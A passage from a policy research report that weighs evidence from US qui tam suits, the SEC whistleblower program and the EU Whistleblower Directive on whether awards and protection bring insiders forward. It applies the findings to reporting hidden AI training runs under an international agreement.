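This is some of the most suggestive evidence that awards bring insiders forward, but it rests on few cases. The percentages imply that fewer than about 20 of the frauds were in health care, with perhaps seven exposed by employees. Health-care workers may also have reasons to report that, say, software salespeople lack, since many belong to professions with their own ethical codes and some see patients harmed. The study includes only frauds that somebody discovered, so if outsiders find it harder to detect fraud in hospitals than in banks, employees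 will account for a larger share of the hospital cases even if they are no more willing to report.

Dyck and colleagues also found that the successful relators in their sample collected $46.7 million on average. Most employees who exposed a fraud received no such award. Of those who gave their names, 82 percent alleged that they were fired, quit under duress or had their responsibilities significantly changed, and many said they would not do it again. The employee stayed anonymous in 45 percent of the cases. Anonymity is of limited use to a relator, who has to file a suit that will eventually become public.

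### What the suits save

A suit can be worth far more than the money it recovers if it also stops fraud that would have continued. Leder-Luis measured this effect for Medicare, the US health insurance program for people over 65 and disabled people. The study covers four groups of successful suits against hundreds of defendants in total. Each group concerns one type of false billing.

For each group, Leder-Luis tracked what Medicare spent on the kind of care named in the suits. He estimated what it would have spent without the suits by combining data on other types of care whose costs had been rising similarly but that no suit had challenged. Economists call this combination a synthetic control. The estimated saving is the gap between actual and predicted spending after the first suit, minus any increase in spending on substitute treatments.

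The savings came to $18.9 billion over five years, about ten times the $1.9 billion the defendants paid in settlements. Much of the savings can come from providers that nobody sued but that stopped billing the same way after seeing what happened to the defendants. Running the whistleblower system cost the federal government less than $108.5 million in 2018.

The tenfold return does not apply to the average suit. Leder-Luis chose the largest successful cases with usable data, which account for about 7 percent of health-care settlements by value, while almost two-thirds of health-care suits recover nothing. The cost figure also leaves out relators' and defendants' legal fees. Some of the spending that stopped may have paid for legitimate treatment, although a separate analysis of one spinal procedure found no sign that patients were harmed.

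The estimate also leaves out some savings, such as those from a hospital that might clean up an unrelated practice after reading about a billing case. The study does not estimate what would have happened if the United States had no whistleblower law, in which case government auditors might have caught some of the same frauds later.

Leder-Luis also points out that the Act pays relators for past losses and not for the future losses they prevent, which adds to the temptation to wait. Suppose two nurses each discover a new scheme that costs Medicare $100,000 a month. One reports it after a month, when triple damages are $300,000 and a 20 percent share is $60,000. The other reports it after five years and receives $3.6 million. If each scheme would have run for five more years without the report, both nurses prevent $6 million in future fraud, but the slower one receives 60 times as much.

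This would be a serious flaw in an AI agreement. A report about an undeclared training run is most valuable before the run ends, when the run has caused little or no damage on which to base a percentage award. Awards for such reports would have to depend on the danger averted or be a fixed sum.

### Record filings, but probably not record numbers of insiders

The number of qui tam suits has risen steeply. Relators filed 712 in fiscal 2023, according to Bureaucracy Times' *DOJ Rewrites the Rules on Whistleblower Suits* (2026), and 980 the next year. They filed a record 1,297 in fiscal 2025, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. The department received more than 780 in the first seven months of fiscal 2026, through April, a pace of over 1,300 a year.

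According to the Justice Department's *FOCUS Initiative for Data Miners Filing Qui Tam Complaints* (2026), more than 45 percent of the suits since the start of fiscal 2024 came from "data miners". These are companies or individuals who search public government data for signs of fraud and have no inside knowledge of the organizations they sue. Many have examined the published lists of businesses that received pandemic loans. The total number of suits therefore doesn't prove that awards are drawing out more insiders.

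A rough calculation suggests that data miners could account for the whole increase. Relators filed about 3,060 suits between October 2023 and April 2026. Excluding the 45 percent filed by data miners leaves about 1,680, or 650 a year. That is slightly below the total for fiscal 2023, although an unknown number of that year's suits also came from data miners. The remaining relators are not all insiders either. In Dey and colleagues' data, 68 percent were current or former employees, and the rest included customers, contractors and many people whose role was unclear.

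The TAF Coalition's *Whistleblowers Had a Record Year in 2025* supports this interpretation. The coalition, which backs whistleblowers and their lawyers, reports that almost all the growth in filings came from outside health care and defense, the two traditional fields for these suits.

The record recoveries also include judgments on which neither the government nor the relators had yet been paid. Qui tam suits accounted for more than $5.3 billion of the $6.8 billion in settlements and judgments in fiscal 2025, but relators received only about $330 million, or 6 percent, well below the usual 15 to 30 percent. The coalition attributes the low share to large judgments still under appeal, among them $1.6 billion against a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson.

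Data miners' suits seem to succeed less often than the cases the government builds itself. The Justice Department counts about 840 settlements and judgments over pandemic relief, and more than three-quarters came from cases it started. This is to be expected, since the department has more detailed data than outsiders do. It does not give a separate success rate for insiders, which would be the most relevant comparison here.

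Claims Journal's *Ex-DOJ Official Sees More False Claims Act Cases Getting Tossed* (2026) reports that Paul Perkins, a former Justice Department official, attributes part of the growth to whistleblowers' use of AI and data analytics. A cash award for exposing breaches of an AI agreement would probably attract similar efforts. Analysts could search satellite images, electricity contracts and shipping records for undeclared datacenters, and some would find real ones. The verification body would need enough staff to sort these from the false alarms. An offer of relocation would attract few of these analysts, since most already live somewhere safe. The number of people applying for relocation would therefore be a better guide to how many insiders the program was reaching than the number of people claiming cash awards.

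### How secure is the promise of an award?

Defendants have argued in court that qui tam suits are unconstitutional. In the Zafirov case, a Florida judge agreed, ruling that the suits violate the Constitution's rules on appointing federal officers. An appeals court overturned that ruling on September 1, 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions* (2026). It sent the case back to the Florida court to decide whether the suits violate other clauses by giving private people powers that belong to the executive branch.

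The government can also end a suit against the relator's wishes. In September 2026 the Justice Department revised its internal guidelines to encourage this, including in suits it had earlier chosen not to join. Senator Chuck Grassley, who led the 1986 reform of the Act, counted roughly 25 such dismissals in 2025, up from about six a year under the previous administration, according to Bureaucracy Times. That number is still small compared with 1,297 new suits.

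A suit may be dismissed for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the report. Brook Jackson, whose employer had run test sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trials, sued over the trials' scientific integrity. The government first declined to join the suit, then intervened to end it, arguing that her claims lacked merit, conflicted with public-health policy and would be a burden to litigate. Judge Willett upheld the dismissal in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group* (November 2026), and also rejected Jackson's claim that her employer had retaliated against her.

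Governments would have similar reasons to drop an inconvenient report about AI, especially one that accused an ally or threatened to break up the agreement. If relocation depended on the authority pursuing the case, an insider could lose her protection for diplomatic reasons after she had taken the risk of reporting.

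## Paying for tips: evidence from the SEC program

People can send the SEC a tip through an online form, and the agency keeps their names secret and does the legal work. A qui tam suit requires a lawyer and takes years, and the relator's name usually becomes public in the end. In fiscal 2025 the SEC received about 20 times as many tips as there were new qui tam suits.

The SEC program therefore shows what happens when awards are large and reporting is easy, but it is harder to study than the False Claims Act. Dodd-Frank applied to the whole country at once, without regional court rulings like the ones Dey and colleagues used, and the SEC doesn't disclose which of its cases began with a tip.

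### Tips since 2011

The SEC's annual reports count tips by fiscal year, which ends on September 30. The first count covers only seven weeks because the program opened in August 2011.

| Fiscal year | All tips | Without the two most prolific senders |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 334 | |
| 2012 | 3,001 | |
| 2013 | 3,238 | |
| 2014 | 3,620 | |
| 2015 | 3,923 | |
| 2016 | 4,218 | |
| 2017 | 4,484 | |
| 2018 | 5,282 | |
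| 2019 | 5,212 | |
| 2020 | 6,911 | |
| 2021 | 12,210 | |
| 2022 | 12,322 | |
| 2023 | 18,354 | about 11,000 |
| 2024 | 24,980 | about 11,000 |
| 2025 | about 27,000 | about 15,000 |

The right-hand column excludes tips from two frequent submitters. They sent the SEC about 7,000 tips in 2023 and 14,000 in 2024, according to Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out?* The SEC attributes about 12,000 of the 2025 tips to the same two people.

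Without them, the recent history looks very different. The total doubled between 2022 and 2024, but tips from everyone else fell by about a tenth. In 2025 the error runs the other way. The total rose by only 8 percent, while tips from everyone else rose by more than a third:

2024: 24,980 − 14,000 ≈ 11,000

2025: 27,000 − 12,000 = 15,000

The SEC rounds its 2025 figures. If each is off by up to 500, everyone else sent between 14,000 and 16,000 tips. That is an increase of 28 to 46 percent, well above the headline rate even at the low end.

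The corrected figures still don't show how many insiders reported. One person can send several tips, and the earlier totals may include other prolific senders. Outsiders can also qualify for an award by working out a violation through their own analysis. Outside the United States, the SEC received the most tips from Canada, the United Kingdom, Italy, Germany and China. Tips from China would be especially relevant to an international agreement, but the SEC doesn't say how many there were or who sent them. The sender matters because an investor who complains about a scam takes a much smaller risk than an engineer who exposes a state project.

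The cause of the growth is also unclear. The counts start with the program, so they can't show how many people would have written to the SEC without awards. Tips grew by about 11 percent a year from 2012 to 2020, then jumped by 77 percent in 2021. The jump followed a record $114 million award in October 2020 but coincided with the pandemic and a boom in amateur stock and cryptocurrency trading, which gave people more to report.

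A change in the law offers a partial test of whether protection affects reporting. In February 2018 the Supreme Court ruled in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* that Dodd-Frank protects people against retaliation only if they have reported to the SEC, so employees who told only their manager lost that protection. Tips to the SEC rose by 18 percent that year, after rising 6 percent the year before, and stayed near the new level in 2019. Crowell & Moring's *SEC Whistleblower Office Reports Record Numbers for FY2018* (2018) attributes part of the rise to the ruling.

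That is plausible, and it suggests that insiders or their lawyers pay attention to the terms of protection. But in the same year, the SEC also granted two of its largest awards up to that point. And some of the new tips may have come from employees who would have complained to their manager anyway and now also wrote to the SEC to be safe. Those tips gave the agency information it would otherwise have missed, but they didn't come from people who would have kept quiet.

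### How many tips lead to an award

In fiscal 2025 the SEC granted awards to 48 people in 31 cases. It received 27,000 tips that year, which works out to one award for every 560 tips, or one for every 310 without the two prolific senders. These ratios understate the tips' value for several reasons.

The main problem is the delay between a tip and its award. An investigation has to end, the SEC has to collect the money, and whistleblowers have to apply and wait for a decision. Many of the people who received awards in 2025 must have sent their tips years earlier, when the SEC received far fewer. If they typically wrote between 2018 and 2020, the awards should be divided by about 5,800 tips a year, which gives one award for every 120 tips. Dividing by the current year's total makes the quality of tips look worse than it was.

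A good tip may also earn nothing. It may lead to a case with sanctions below $1 million, or to one where the violator has no money left to collect. It may arrive after someone else has reported the same facts, or help the SEC understand a market without leading to a case. And an award doesn't prove that a tip exposed something new, since the SEC also pays people who help with an investigation already under way.

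The size of an award depends heavily on this help. One group of whistleblowers shared about $12 million after meeting SEC staff many times and contributing to a wider investigation. Other whistleblowers help investigators decipher transactions, find witnesses and draft subpoenas. The verification body under an AI agreement would probably need similar help to interpret server logs or chip inventories. This is a practical reason for relocation, because an engineer who has reached safety can answer questions for months, while one still inside a secret project may be able to send only one message.

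The SEC also refused awards to 275 people in 2025, so 15 percent of the people whose claims it decided received one. This rate is also a poor measure of tip quality, because people can apply for a share of any large case the SEC wins, even if it had nothing to do with their tip. The agency banned five people from the program that year for frivolous claims.

In 2025 the SEC reduced eight awards because the whistleblower had unreasonably delayed reporting, and another four because the whistleblower had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it. So the SEC does penalize waiting, but some whistleblowers still wait.

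### What whistleblowers add to a case

In *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, Call, Martin, Sharp and Wilde (2018) avoided the problem of counting tips by starting with US enforcement actions over misleading company accounts. They then used government records of employees' allegations to see which actions involved a whistleblower.

When a whistleblower was involved, companies and their employees paid larger penalties, and guilty executives received longer prison sentences. In a working-paper version, the average differences were about $93 million for the company, $57 million for its employees and 27 months in prison. Regulators also began proceedings sooner.

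These differences may partly reflect the kind of fraud that attracts whistleblowers. A big fraud has more witnesses than a small one, so someone is more likely to report it, and it brings heavier penalties whether or not anyone does. Call and colleagues controlled for other features of the cases, but no set of accounting figures fully captures how serious a fraud was. The averages are also sensitive to a few enormous cases.

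The finding about speed is compatible with the evidence from the False Claims Act, where investigations grew longer after awards increased, because the studies measured different periods. Call and colleagues looked at how soon regulators began proceedings, while Dey and colleagues looked at how long the government spent examining a suit that a relator had already filed. A tip can bring forward the start of a case and also give investigators more to examine.

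For an AI agreement, starting an investigation early would matter more than collecting a large fine. The SEC awarded about $2 million for the kind of tip that would be needed. The tipster alerted staff to a possible investment fraud that was still going on, which led them to open an investigation and helped stop the fraud.

Most of the actions that Call and colleagues studied came before the SEC paid its first award, in August 2012. Their results are therefore evidence that insiders' information is valuable, but they can't show that people who report for money are as useful as those who report for other reasons.

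### Did the program deter fraud?

Some managers will not cheat if they expect employees to report them. Berger and Lee (2022) looked for this effect in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* They used state pension funds to identify a comparison group of companies for which the new program changed little.

Some states have their own false claims acts. If such a state's pension fund owns shares in a company that falsifies its accounts, the state is one of the victims, so an employee could sue and collect a share of the recovery even before Dodd-Frank. Dodd-Frank made less difference to these companies than to companies without such shareholders, and Berger and Lee compared the two groups using difference-in-differences.

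After the program began, accounting fraud became 12 to 22 percent less likely at the newly exposed companies, relative to the comparison group. A 5 percent chance of fraud, for example, would fall to between 3.9 and 4.4 percent.

The true effect could be larger than the estimate. Dodd-Frank also gave employees at the comparison companies a new way to earn an award, so those companies were affected to some degree too. Researchers can see only the frauds that come to light or leave traces in the accounts. If the program led employees to expose a larger share of frauds, the observed number would fall by less than the real number. The estimate could also be too high, since pension funds don't choose their shares at random and the two groups of companies may have been following different trends for other reasons.

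Two other studies support the idea that whistleblowing deters misconduct. Wiedman and Zhu (2023) found a deterrent effect on violations in companies' financial reports, in *The Deterrent Effect of the SEC Whistleblower Program on Financial Reporting Securities Violations*. Raleigh found one on insider trading (trading on confidential information), in *The Deterrent Effect of Whistleblowing on Insider Trading*. The agreement across different violations is encouraging, but Dodd-Frank changed many other rules for companies and banks after the 2008 financial crisis, so any before-and-after comparison depends heavily on the choice of comparison group.

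Deterrence is only indirect evidence about reporting, because it depends on how likely managers think employees are to report. Suppose that 2 percent of employees would report a fraud for an award, but managers read about $100 million payouts and assume that 20 percent would. Fraud could fall sharply even though almost nobody had become more willing to report. Awards could also make employees eager to report without deterring fraud, if managers had never heard of the program.

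An offer of relocation could deter violations in the same way even if no engineer accepted it, because the leaders of a secret project would have to wonder which of their staff might leave. But a corporate executive who fears exposure can usually only keep cheating or stop, whereas a government can also confiscate its staff's passports and watch their families. The deterrence found in American companies may therefore not carry over to states.

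### Violations that leave a record

In a 2026 article for ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, Jochnowitz, Singer and Birjandi examined which violations the SEC punishes. They used AI to extract information from more than 5,000 SEC documents covering about 3,149 enforcement actions from 2011 to 2025. All the actions came from cases with sanctions above $1 million, so they could in principle have led to awards.

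| Violation | Sanctions in actions that include it |
|---|---|
| Poor or false company records | $33.3 billion |
| Breach of duty to shareholders or clients | $25.9 billion |
| False or misleading statements to investors | $18.3 billion |
| Bribery of foreign officials | $9.8 billion |
| Market manipulation | about $6 billion |
| Insider trading | $666 million |

Sanctions totaled $55.8 billion. The first three rows alone add up to more than that because an action involving several violations counts in full under each.

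Violations in the largest categories leave documents inside a company, where employees, lawyers and compliance officers can find them. Market manipulation is harder for insiders to see, since proving it may require trading data from several exchanges and brokers. Jochnowitz and colleagues suggest that the program reinforces this pattern because insiders report what they can document, the SEC becomes expert in those violations, and similar cases then become easier to bring.

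They acknowledge that their data can't confirm this. The SEC doesn't say which cases involved a whistleblower, and some violations may simply be more common or bring heavier penalties. They work for Outten & Golden, a law firm that represents whistleblowers before the SEC, and they suggest making more use of outside analysts, who could become the firm's clients.

The figures may also overstate the sanctions for particular violations. One of the record-keeping violations is the use of private messaging apps for business. Jochnowitz and colleagues link 84 actions over such messages to about $5.8 billion in sanctions, while the SEC (2026), in its enforcement results for fiscal 2025, counts 95 actions with penalties of $2.3 billion. Counting the whole sanction when an action also involves other violations could explain much of the gap. If so, the $33.3 billion for company records also overstates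 what companies paid for bad records.

Missing data may distort the comparison further. Jochnowitz and colleagues report an average sanction of $58.8 million for actions involving records and $26.4 million for those involving misleading statements. Dividing total sanctions by these averages gives the number of actions with a known sanction, which is about 570 of 949 for records and about 690 of 1,674 for misleading statements. The sanction therefore seems to be missing for 40 percent of the records actions and almost 60 percent of the misleading-statement actions, which would make misleading statements look less important than they are.

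The SEC's count of tips also complicates the explanation that whistleblowers mainly report what leaves records inside companies. Market manipulation, which leaves fewer such records, was the largest category in 2025, with 28 percent of tips, while company disclosures and finances accounted for only 11 percent. Senders choose the category themselves, and the two prolific senders may account for many of the manipulation tips. Still, the most likely explanation is that many people suspect manipulation but few can prove it. Access to records seems to affect the quality of tips more than their number.

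Hidden AI projects would probably be easier to document than market manipulation. A large training run leaves purchase orders, electricity bills, job schedules and logs, and many employees see at least some of them. Banned research by a small team may leave little more than code and conversations. The SEC's experience therefore suggests that awards would work better for exposing large undeclared training runs than small research projects, although inspectors are least likely to find the small projects by themselves.

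### Why awards fell

An insider has to believe that the authority will keep its promise. People who represent whistleblowers have worried about the SEC's recent record because its total awards fell from $255 million in fiscal 2024 to $60 million in 2025. Awards recovered to more than $158 million in 2026, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026).

| Fiscal year | Total awards | People | Average |
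|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $564 million | 108 | $5.2 million |
| 2022 | $229 million | 103 | $2.2 million |
| 2023 | almost $600 million | 68 | $8.8 million |
| 2024 | $255 million | 47 | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | $60 million | 48 | $1.3 million |
| 2026 | $158 million | 65 | $2.4 million |

The total amount awarded fell in 2025, but the number of recipients didn't. Half of the decline came from a single case. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024), two people split about $98 million that year, and nobody received a similar amount in 2025. The 2026 total also depends on a few people. One whistleblower's April award of more than $50 million (Bloomberg Law, *SEC Awards Whistleblower Over $50 Million for Enforcement Tip*, 2026) made up almost a third of it.

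Most recipients get far less than the average award. By August 2026 the SEC had awarded $88 million to 25 people, according to *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* (Wang, 2026). Nearly 90 percent went to three of them, and the other 22 received an average of about $400,000 each. For a cautious engineer thinking about reporting, these smaller awards are a better guide than the overall average.

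Smoak (2026), in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, sees the recent figures as a sign that the SEC has become stingier, though it still supports the program. But total awards can fall even if the SEC pays the same percentages, because they apply to the money it collects. Under a 2020 rule, the SEC normally pays the maximum 30 percent if it expects the award to be no more than $5 million and the whistleblower did nothing wrong. This makes smaller awards fairly predictable once a case succeeds. We can't tell from the totals whether the SEC has cut its percentages in larger cases.

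The money those percentages apply to is shrinking. WilmerHale reports that the SEC obtained orders for $8.2 billion in 2024 and $1.1 billion in 2026. The 2025 total was $17.9 billion, or $2.7 billion after the SEC's own adjustments, which, among other things, remove amounts already settled elsewhere. The agency's current leaders have turned away from record-keeping cases and say they care more about fraud and harm to investors than about large penalties.

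The drop in sanctions may hold down awards for years. The program had paid about $2.2 billion by the end of 2024, or 4 percent of the $55.8 billion in sanctions that Jochnowitz and colleagues counted. At the same ratio, the $1.1 billion in sanctions from 2026 would lead to only about $44 million in awards. The ratio is rough, because the two totals cover slightly different periods and the SEC never collects some of the money it is owed. Still, a change in enforcement policy can make reporting less profitable even if the whistleblower rules stay the same.

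The SEC has enough money to pay the awards it has already promised. It pays them from a fund that collects sanctions from securities violators in general, which held $319 million at the end of fiscal 2025. The fund paid out $170 million that year, mostly for awards granted earlier. A similar fund could pay for awards and relocations under an AI agreement, even if a government ran the secret project and refused to pay a fine.

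### Denials and trust

The SEC denied all 24 of the whistleblower award claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. It was only the second time since 2016 that the agency had made no awards in the first quarter of a fiscal year. Sadoudi (2026) reports in *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments* that advocates fear people will become less willing to come forward.

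Sean McKessy, the first head of the SEC's whistleblower office, who now represents whistleblowers, is more optimistic. In Phillips & Cohen's *SEC Whistleblower Program Annual Report for FY 2025* (2026), he interprets the denials as a sign that the agency is working through its backlog. His firm has an interest in reassuring future clients, but his interpretation fits other evidence. The SEC invites claims after every case with sanctions above $1 million, including cases its own inspectors started. Jochnowitz and colleagues explain that the messaging-app cases, of which there were 52 in 2024, could therefore attract many claims from people who had contributed nothing. Rejecting those claims would make the program look harsher without hurting anyone who had given useful information.

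The SEC's later awards also count against the most pessimistic view, because they suggest that a few months of denials are a poor guide to how it treats whistleblowers. By the end of the fiscal year it had granted awards to 65 people, the most since 2023. If Wang's August figure and the SEC's final count use the same definitions, 40 of the 65 were granted awards in the last seven weeks of the year.

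Some honest people lose their award because of the rules. One man told a journalist about a possible foreign bribery scheme and took the information to the SEC only when its investigation was well under way. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the decision to pay him nothing, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Upholds SEC Denial Of Whistleblower Award*. The rule rewards people for coming to the agency early, but it can deny awards to those who didn't know the program existed or didn't trust the government. A rule like this would do much more harm in a relocation program, since a person who goes to the press first may be in even greater danger.

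There is no sign yet that lower awards have reduced the number of tips. In fiscal 2025, awards fell by three-quarters, while tips from everyone except the two prolific senders rose by more than a third. But few potential whistleblowers could have known about the fall during that year. Whistleblower Network News reported it in October 2025, just after the fiscal year ended, and the SEC published its annual figures in February 2026. Fiscal 2026 is the first real test, though an imperfect one, because the year brought both a discouraging start and a recovery.

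Earlier years don't show a close link between awards and tips either. The SEC paid almost $600 million in 2023, its highest annual total, and tips from everyone else stayed at about 11,000 in 2024. Those tips rose sharply in 2025, after awards fell by more than half in 2024. A handful of annual totals can't rule out an effect, especially when market conditions and online scams also change the number of complaints. But the totals fit the evidence from the False Claims Act, where larger awards brought few extra suits.

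The secrecy that protects whistleblowers makes it hard for others to judge how the SEC treats them. The agency removes names and most identifying details from its orders, so an engineer who reads one can't ask the person who was paid whether reporting was worth it. A relocation program would have to hide even more, including where people live and sometimes whether they are alive. An outside auditor could check the files in private and publish how many people applied, how many the program moved and how long they waited. That would give insiders some reason to trust the program even though they can't meet the people it has helped.

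## Protection without payment: the EU Directive and related evidence

Both American programs combine awards with protection against retaliation, so their results can't show what protection achieves without money. The EU's Whistleblower Directive looks like a better test, because it requires member states to protect whistleblowers without providing for payment. It covers breaches in many areas of EU law, including the AI Act.

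All 27 member states now have laws to carry out the directive, up from fewer than half before, according to *Six Years, Three Reports, One Verdict* (Nowers, 2026). It is much harder to tell whether more insiders report violations as a result.

### Twenty-seven laws, few comparable figures

Only four member states met the December 2021 deadline, and Estonia and Poland were about three years late. The European Commission, which enforces EU law, opened proceedings against 24 states. The EU's Court of Justice eventually fined six of them: Poland, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Luxembourg, Estonia and Germany.

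Denmark's law took effect in December 2021 and Germany's not until July 2023, so for a year and a half Danish employees had protections that German employees lacked. A difference-in-differences study could compare how reports changed in the two countries over that period. But it would need counts from both countries from before and after the Danish law took effect, and Germany's federal reporting office opened only when the German law took effect, so it has no earlier counts.

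The existing figures are hard to combine. NEIWA (2026), the network of European authorities that handle whistleblowers' reports, told the Commission that many states send it partial data that often can't be compared. NEIWA blames the directive's loose wording, which does not require every authority to collect the same figures, and concludes that the data do not reliably show the rules' effect.

The Commission also counts more narrowly than some national offices. Germany's federal office includes every report it receives in its published total, but the Commission wants figures only for reports from people the directive covers, mainly those who learned of the breach through their work. A European total would therefore be smaller than the sum of the national figures.

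The European Commission had until December 17, 2025 to assess the impact of the national laws. According to Nowers, the public consultation had only just closed at the end of April 2026, and the final report was due by the end of that year. Without better data, the Commission will find it harder to assess whether people use the laws than to assess the laws themselves.

### What the national counts show

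The table gives recent counts from three countries. They differ in what they cover, so they can't rank the countries.

| Authority | Period | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Germany's federal reporting office | July–December 2023 | 410 |
| | 2024 | 1,802 |
| | January–June 2025 | over 1,400 |
| Italy's anti-corruption authority (ANAC) | 2025 | 1,931 |
| Ireland's tax authority, from outside its own staff and within it | 2024 | 171 |
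| | 2025 | 241 |

The German figures come from the Externe Meldestelle des Bundes' *Jahresbericht 2024* (2025), the federal office's annual report. Monthly averages give a fairer comparison because the first count covers only half a year. The average more than tripled in under two years, from about 68 reports a month in late 2023 to 150 in 2024 and more than 230 in early 2025. Reports rose markedly again in 2025 as a whole, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Externe Meldestelle legt Jahresbericht für 2025 vor* (2026), a notice from the German parliament.

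Other countries report increases too. In Ireland, protected disclosures to Revenue rose by 41 percent in a year, according to the Irish Examiner's *Protected disclosures made to Revenue up 40% in 2025* (2026). In Denmark, the number of whistleblower cases has risen steadily since 2022, according to Whistleblowing Monitor's *New Annual Report on Whistleblowing in Denmark*.

A new office would probably receive more reports each year as more people heard of it, even if the new laws had made nobody braver. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, note that employees are often unaware of regulators' programs. The head of the German office attributes the increase to growing awareness and growing trust, but the counts don't show how much each contributed.

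Some of the reports might previously have gone elsewhere. Kölbel (2025), in *Die Institutionalisierung externen Whistleblowings in Deutschland durch die externe Meldestelle des Bundes*, a study of the German office, points out that people could already report most of these violations to the police, prosecutors or specialist regulators. People who use the office don't have to work out which authority is responsible. They also have better legal protection, because the new law protects people who go straight to the office. Under the older case law, which still applies to reports to the police or other agencies, employees usually have to try to fix the problem internally first.

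The counts could also fail to show an improvement. The directive requires many employers to set up internal channels, and reports that stay inside a company don't appear in an authority's figures. Suppose 70 employees report a breach each year, 50 to their employer and 20 to the authorities. If better internal channels raise the total to 100, with 90 reporting to their employer and 10 to the authorities, reporting rises by 43 percent but the official count halves.

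Insiders report internally far more often than externally. According to Kölbel's review of earlier research, somewhere between a few percent and the low tens of percent of insiders who know of violations take their information outside. Most of those willing to report try their own organization first, often several times, even where outside authorities offer anonymity, protection and awards. Several German regulators had reporting channels that practically nobody used.

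Most whistleblowers report internally first, but under an AI agreement that would be useless if the organization's leaders ordered the violation. An engineer on a covert training run would have to go directly to an outsider, so evidence from accountants and factory workers may overstate how many engineers would contact a foreign inspector.

### How many reports lead anywhere

In 2024 the German office passed 71 cases to prosecutors and 143 to other authorities, such as tax and workplace-safety agencies. Internal investigations at the company or public body concerned followed in 23 cases. Some cases may be counted more than once, so the total is at most 237, or 13 percent of the number of reports that year. Prosecutors told the office that they had opened investigations in 33 cases, and it heard of no court proceedings.

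Those numbers are a poor measure of how many reports were true. Many of the 2024 reports arrived in the autumn, too late for a result that year. The office also receives complaints that the law doesn't cover, such as disputes in private life or claims that a court got a case wrong. According to Kölbel, it had 11 full-time positions at the start of 2025, fewer than lawmakers had planned for.

*Undicesima Giornata dei Responsabili Anticorruzione* (2026) reports that Italy's anti-corruption authority, ANAC, opened 1,931 files in 2025, of which 1,517 concerned the public sector and 414 the private sector. ANAC could not proceed with 460 of the files (24 percent) because they did not meet the legal conditions for reporting outside the organization. The other 76 percent met those conditions, which is little indication of whether the allegations were correct.

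Italy's 24 percent rejection rate counts reports that failed a legal condition, so it would fall if the law let more people report, even if the quality of reports stayed the same. Comparing it with Germany's 13 percent, which counts cases that someone took further, would be meaningless.

In NEIWA's survey of 28 authorities, *Results of the Working group on Whistleblower's reports* (2025), the most common complaints about anonymous reports were that they contained too little information or were hard to verify. Anonymous reports made up less than a fifth of the total at eight authorities, including those in France and the Netherlands, but more than four-fifths in Greece and Sweden.

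Anonymous reports led to investigations much more often at authorities with a channel that lets officials ask questions without learning the person's name. Such a channel appears to help, but only nine authorities could give a figure for investigations, and those with such a channel may also have had more staff or broader powers.

Germany introduced a channel of this kind in July 2024. Before that, people could report anonymously but had to set up their own way of staying in touch, such as a neutral email address. More than 90 percent of reports now arrive through the new channel, and the total number of reports rose markedly from September. The timing is consistent with the idea that safer communication encourages people to report, but the office was only a year old and growing anyway.

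The German office still struggles with people who send a report and never check for a reply. It can't ask them which details would identify them, so it often can't pass the report on without risking exposing them. A verification body would face the same difficulty with an engineer who managed to send only one message from a secret site.

### Strong prohibitions, weak remedies

Several assessments published in 2026 examine the laws themselves. The most systematic comes from two organizations that support whistleblowers, the Government Accountability Project and the Whistleblowing International Network. According to Nowers, they scored the laws of all 27 EU countries against 20 standards of good practice. The scores ranged from 10 to 18 and averaged 14.2.

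The laws did best on whom they protect, with 94 percent compliance, and on banning retaliation, with 91 percent. They did much worse on remedies for retaliation. Non-compliance was 50 percent on full compensation and 44 percent on interim relief, the help whistleblowers get while their case is still in court. In a country that falls short on these remedies, an employee may have a clear right not to lose her job and still go without pay for years while she enforces it.

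Compliance was lowest, at 15 percent, on protection for people who report violations as part of their job. In an AI company, this gap could affect compliance officers who check chip inventories and security specialists who review access logs, who are among the people most likely to notice an undeclared project.

In *How Effective is Whistleblower Protection in the EU?*, a report for Transparency International and partner organizations, Rebegea and Terracol (2026) found similar gaps in remedies. They also found that authorities are short of money and struggle to prevent retaliation. Penalties for breaking the rules range from €15 to €1 million, according to Nowers's summary, and courts and authorities rarely impose them.

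NEIWA's members describe the same weakness. Many cannot fine an employer who retaliates, and often nobody can suspend a dismissal while a court considers it. One proposal is to give people official whistleblower status as soon as they report, so that protection begins before the employer reacts.

These findings come mostly from campaigners who want stronger laws and from authorities that want more powers. Still, the EESC's *Evaluation of the Whistle-blower Protection Directive* reaches a compatible conclusion. The EESC is an EU advisory body that represents employers as well as trade unions and other groups. It visited five countries and found clearer laws and better reporting channels, but also slow procedures and a persistent fear of retaliation.

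None of this measures how many people stay silent because of the gaps. A country could raise its legal score by copying a sentence from the directive into its law without any employee noticing. Whistleblowing Monitor's *Tracking Implementation of EU Directive 2019/1937* (2026) rates no member state as fully compliant, yet people continue to report violations.

A country's legal compliance may reveal little about whistleblowers' experience there. Luxembourg was one of the six countries fined for adopting its law late. But in interviews by the VoiceGuard project, which Nowers also summarizes, 80 percent of respondents in Luxembourg felt that the authorities or employer had handled their report professionally. Sixty percent felt protected from retaliation, compared with 12.5 percent across the other five countries. The project interviewed only 16 whistleblowers in all, so these percentages may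 represent a handful of people. That is too few to prove that Luxembourg's system works, but the results are a reason to look at it more closely.

### Gaps that would matter for AI

Some of the problems that NEIWA's members describe would be more serious for an insider in a secret AI project than for an ordinary employee:

- Some countries exclude members of the armed forces or intelligence services from protection. A government that ran a covert training project could staff it with these people.
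- It is unclear whether prosecutors can charge whistleblowers with a separate crime, such as making an unauthorized recording, if they needed it to prove the violation. An engineer who copied server logs would face the same uncertainty.
- The directive's definition of retaliation covers only what happens in connection with work. Threats against a relative would be outside it.
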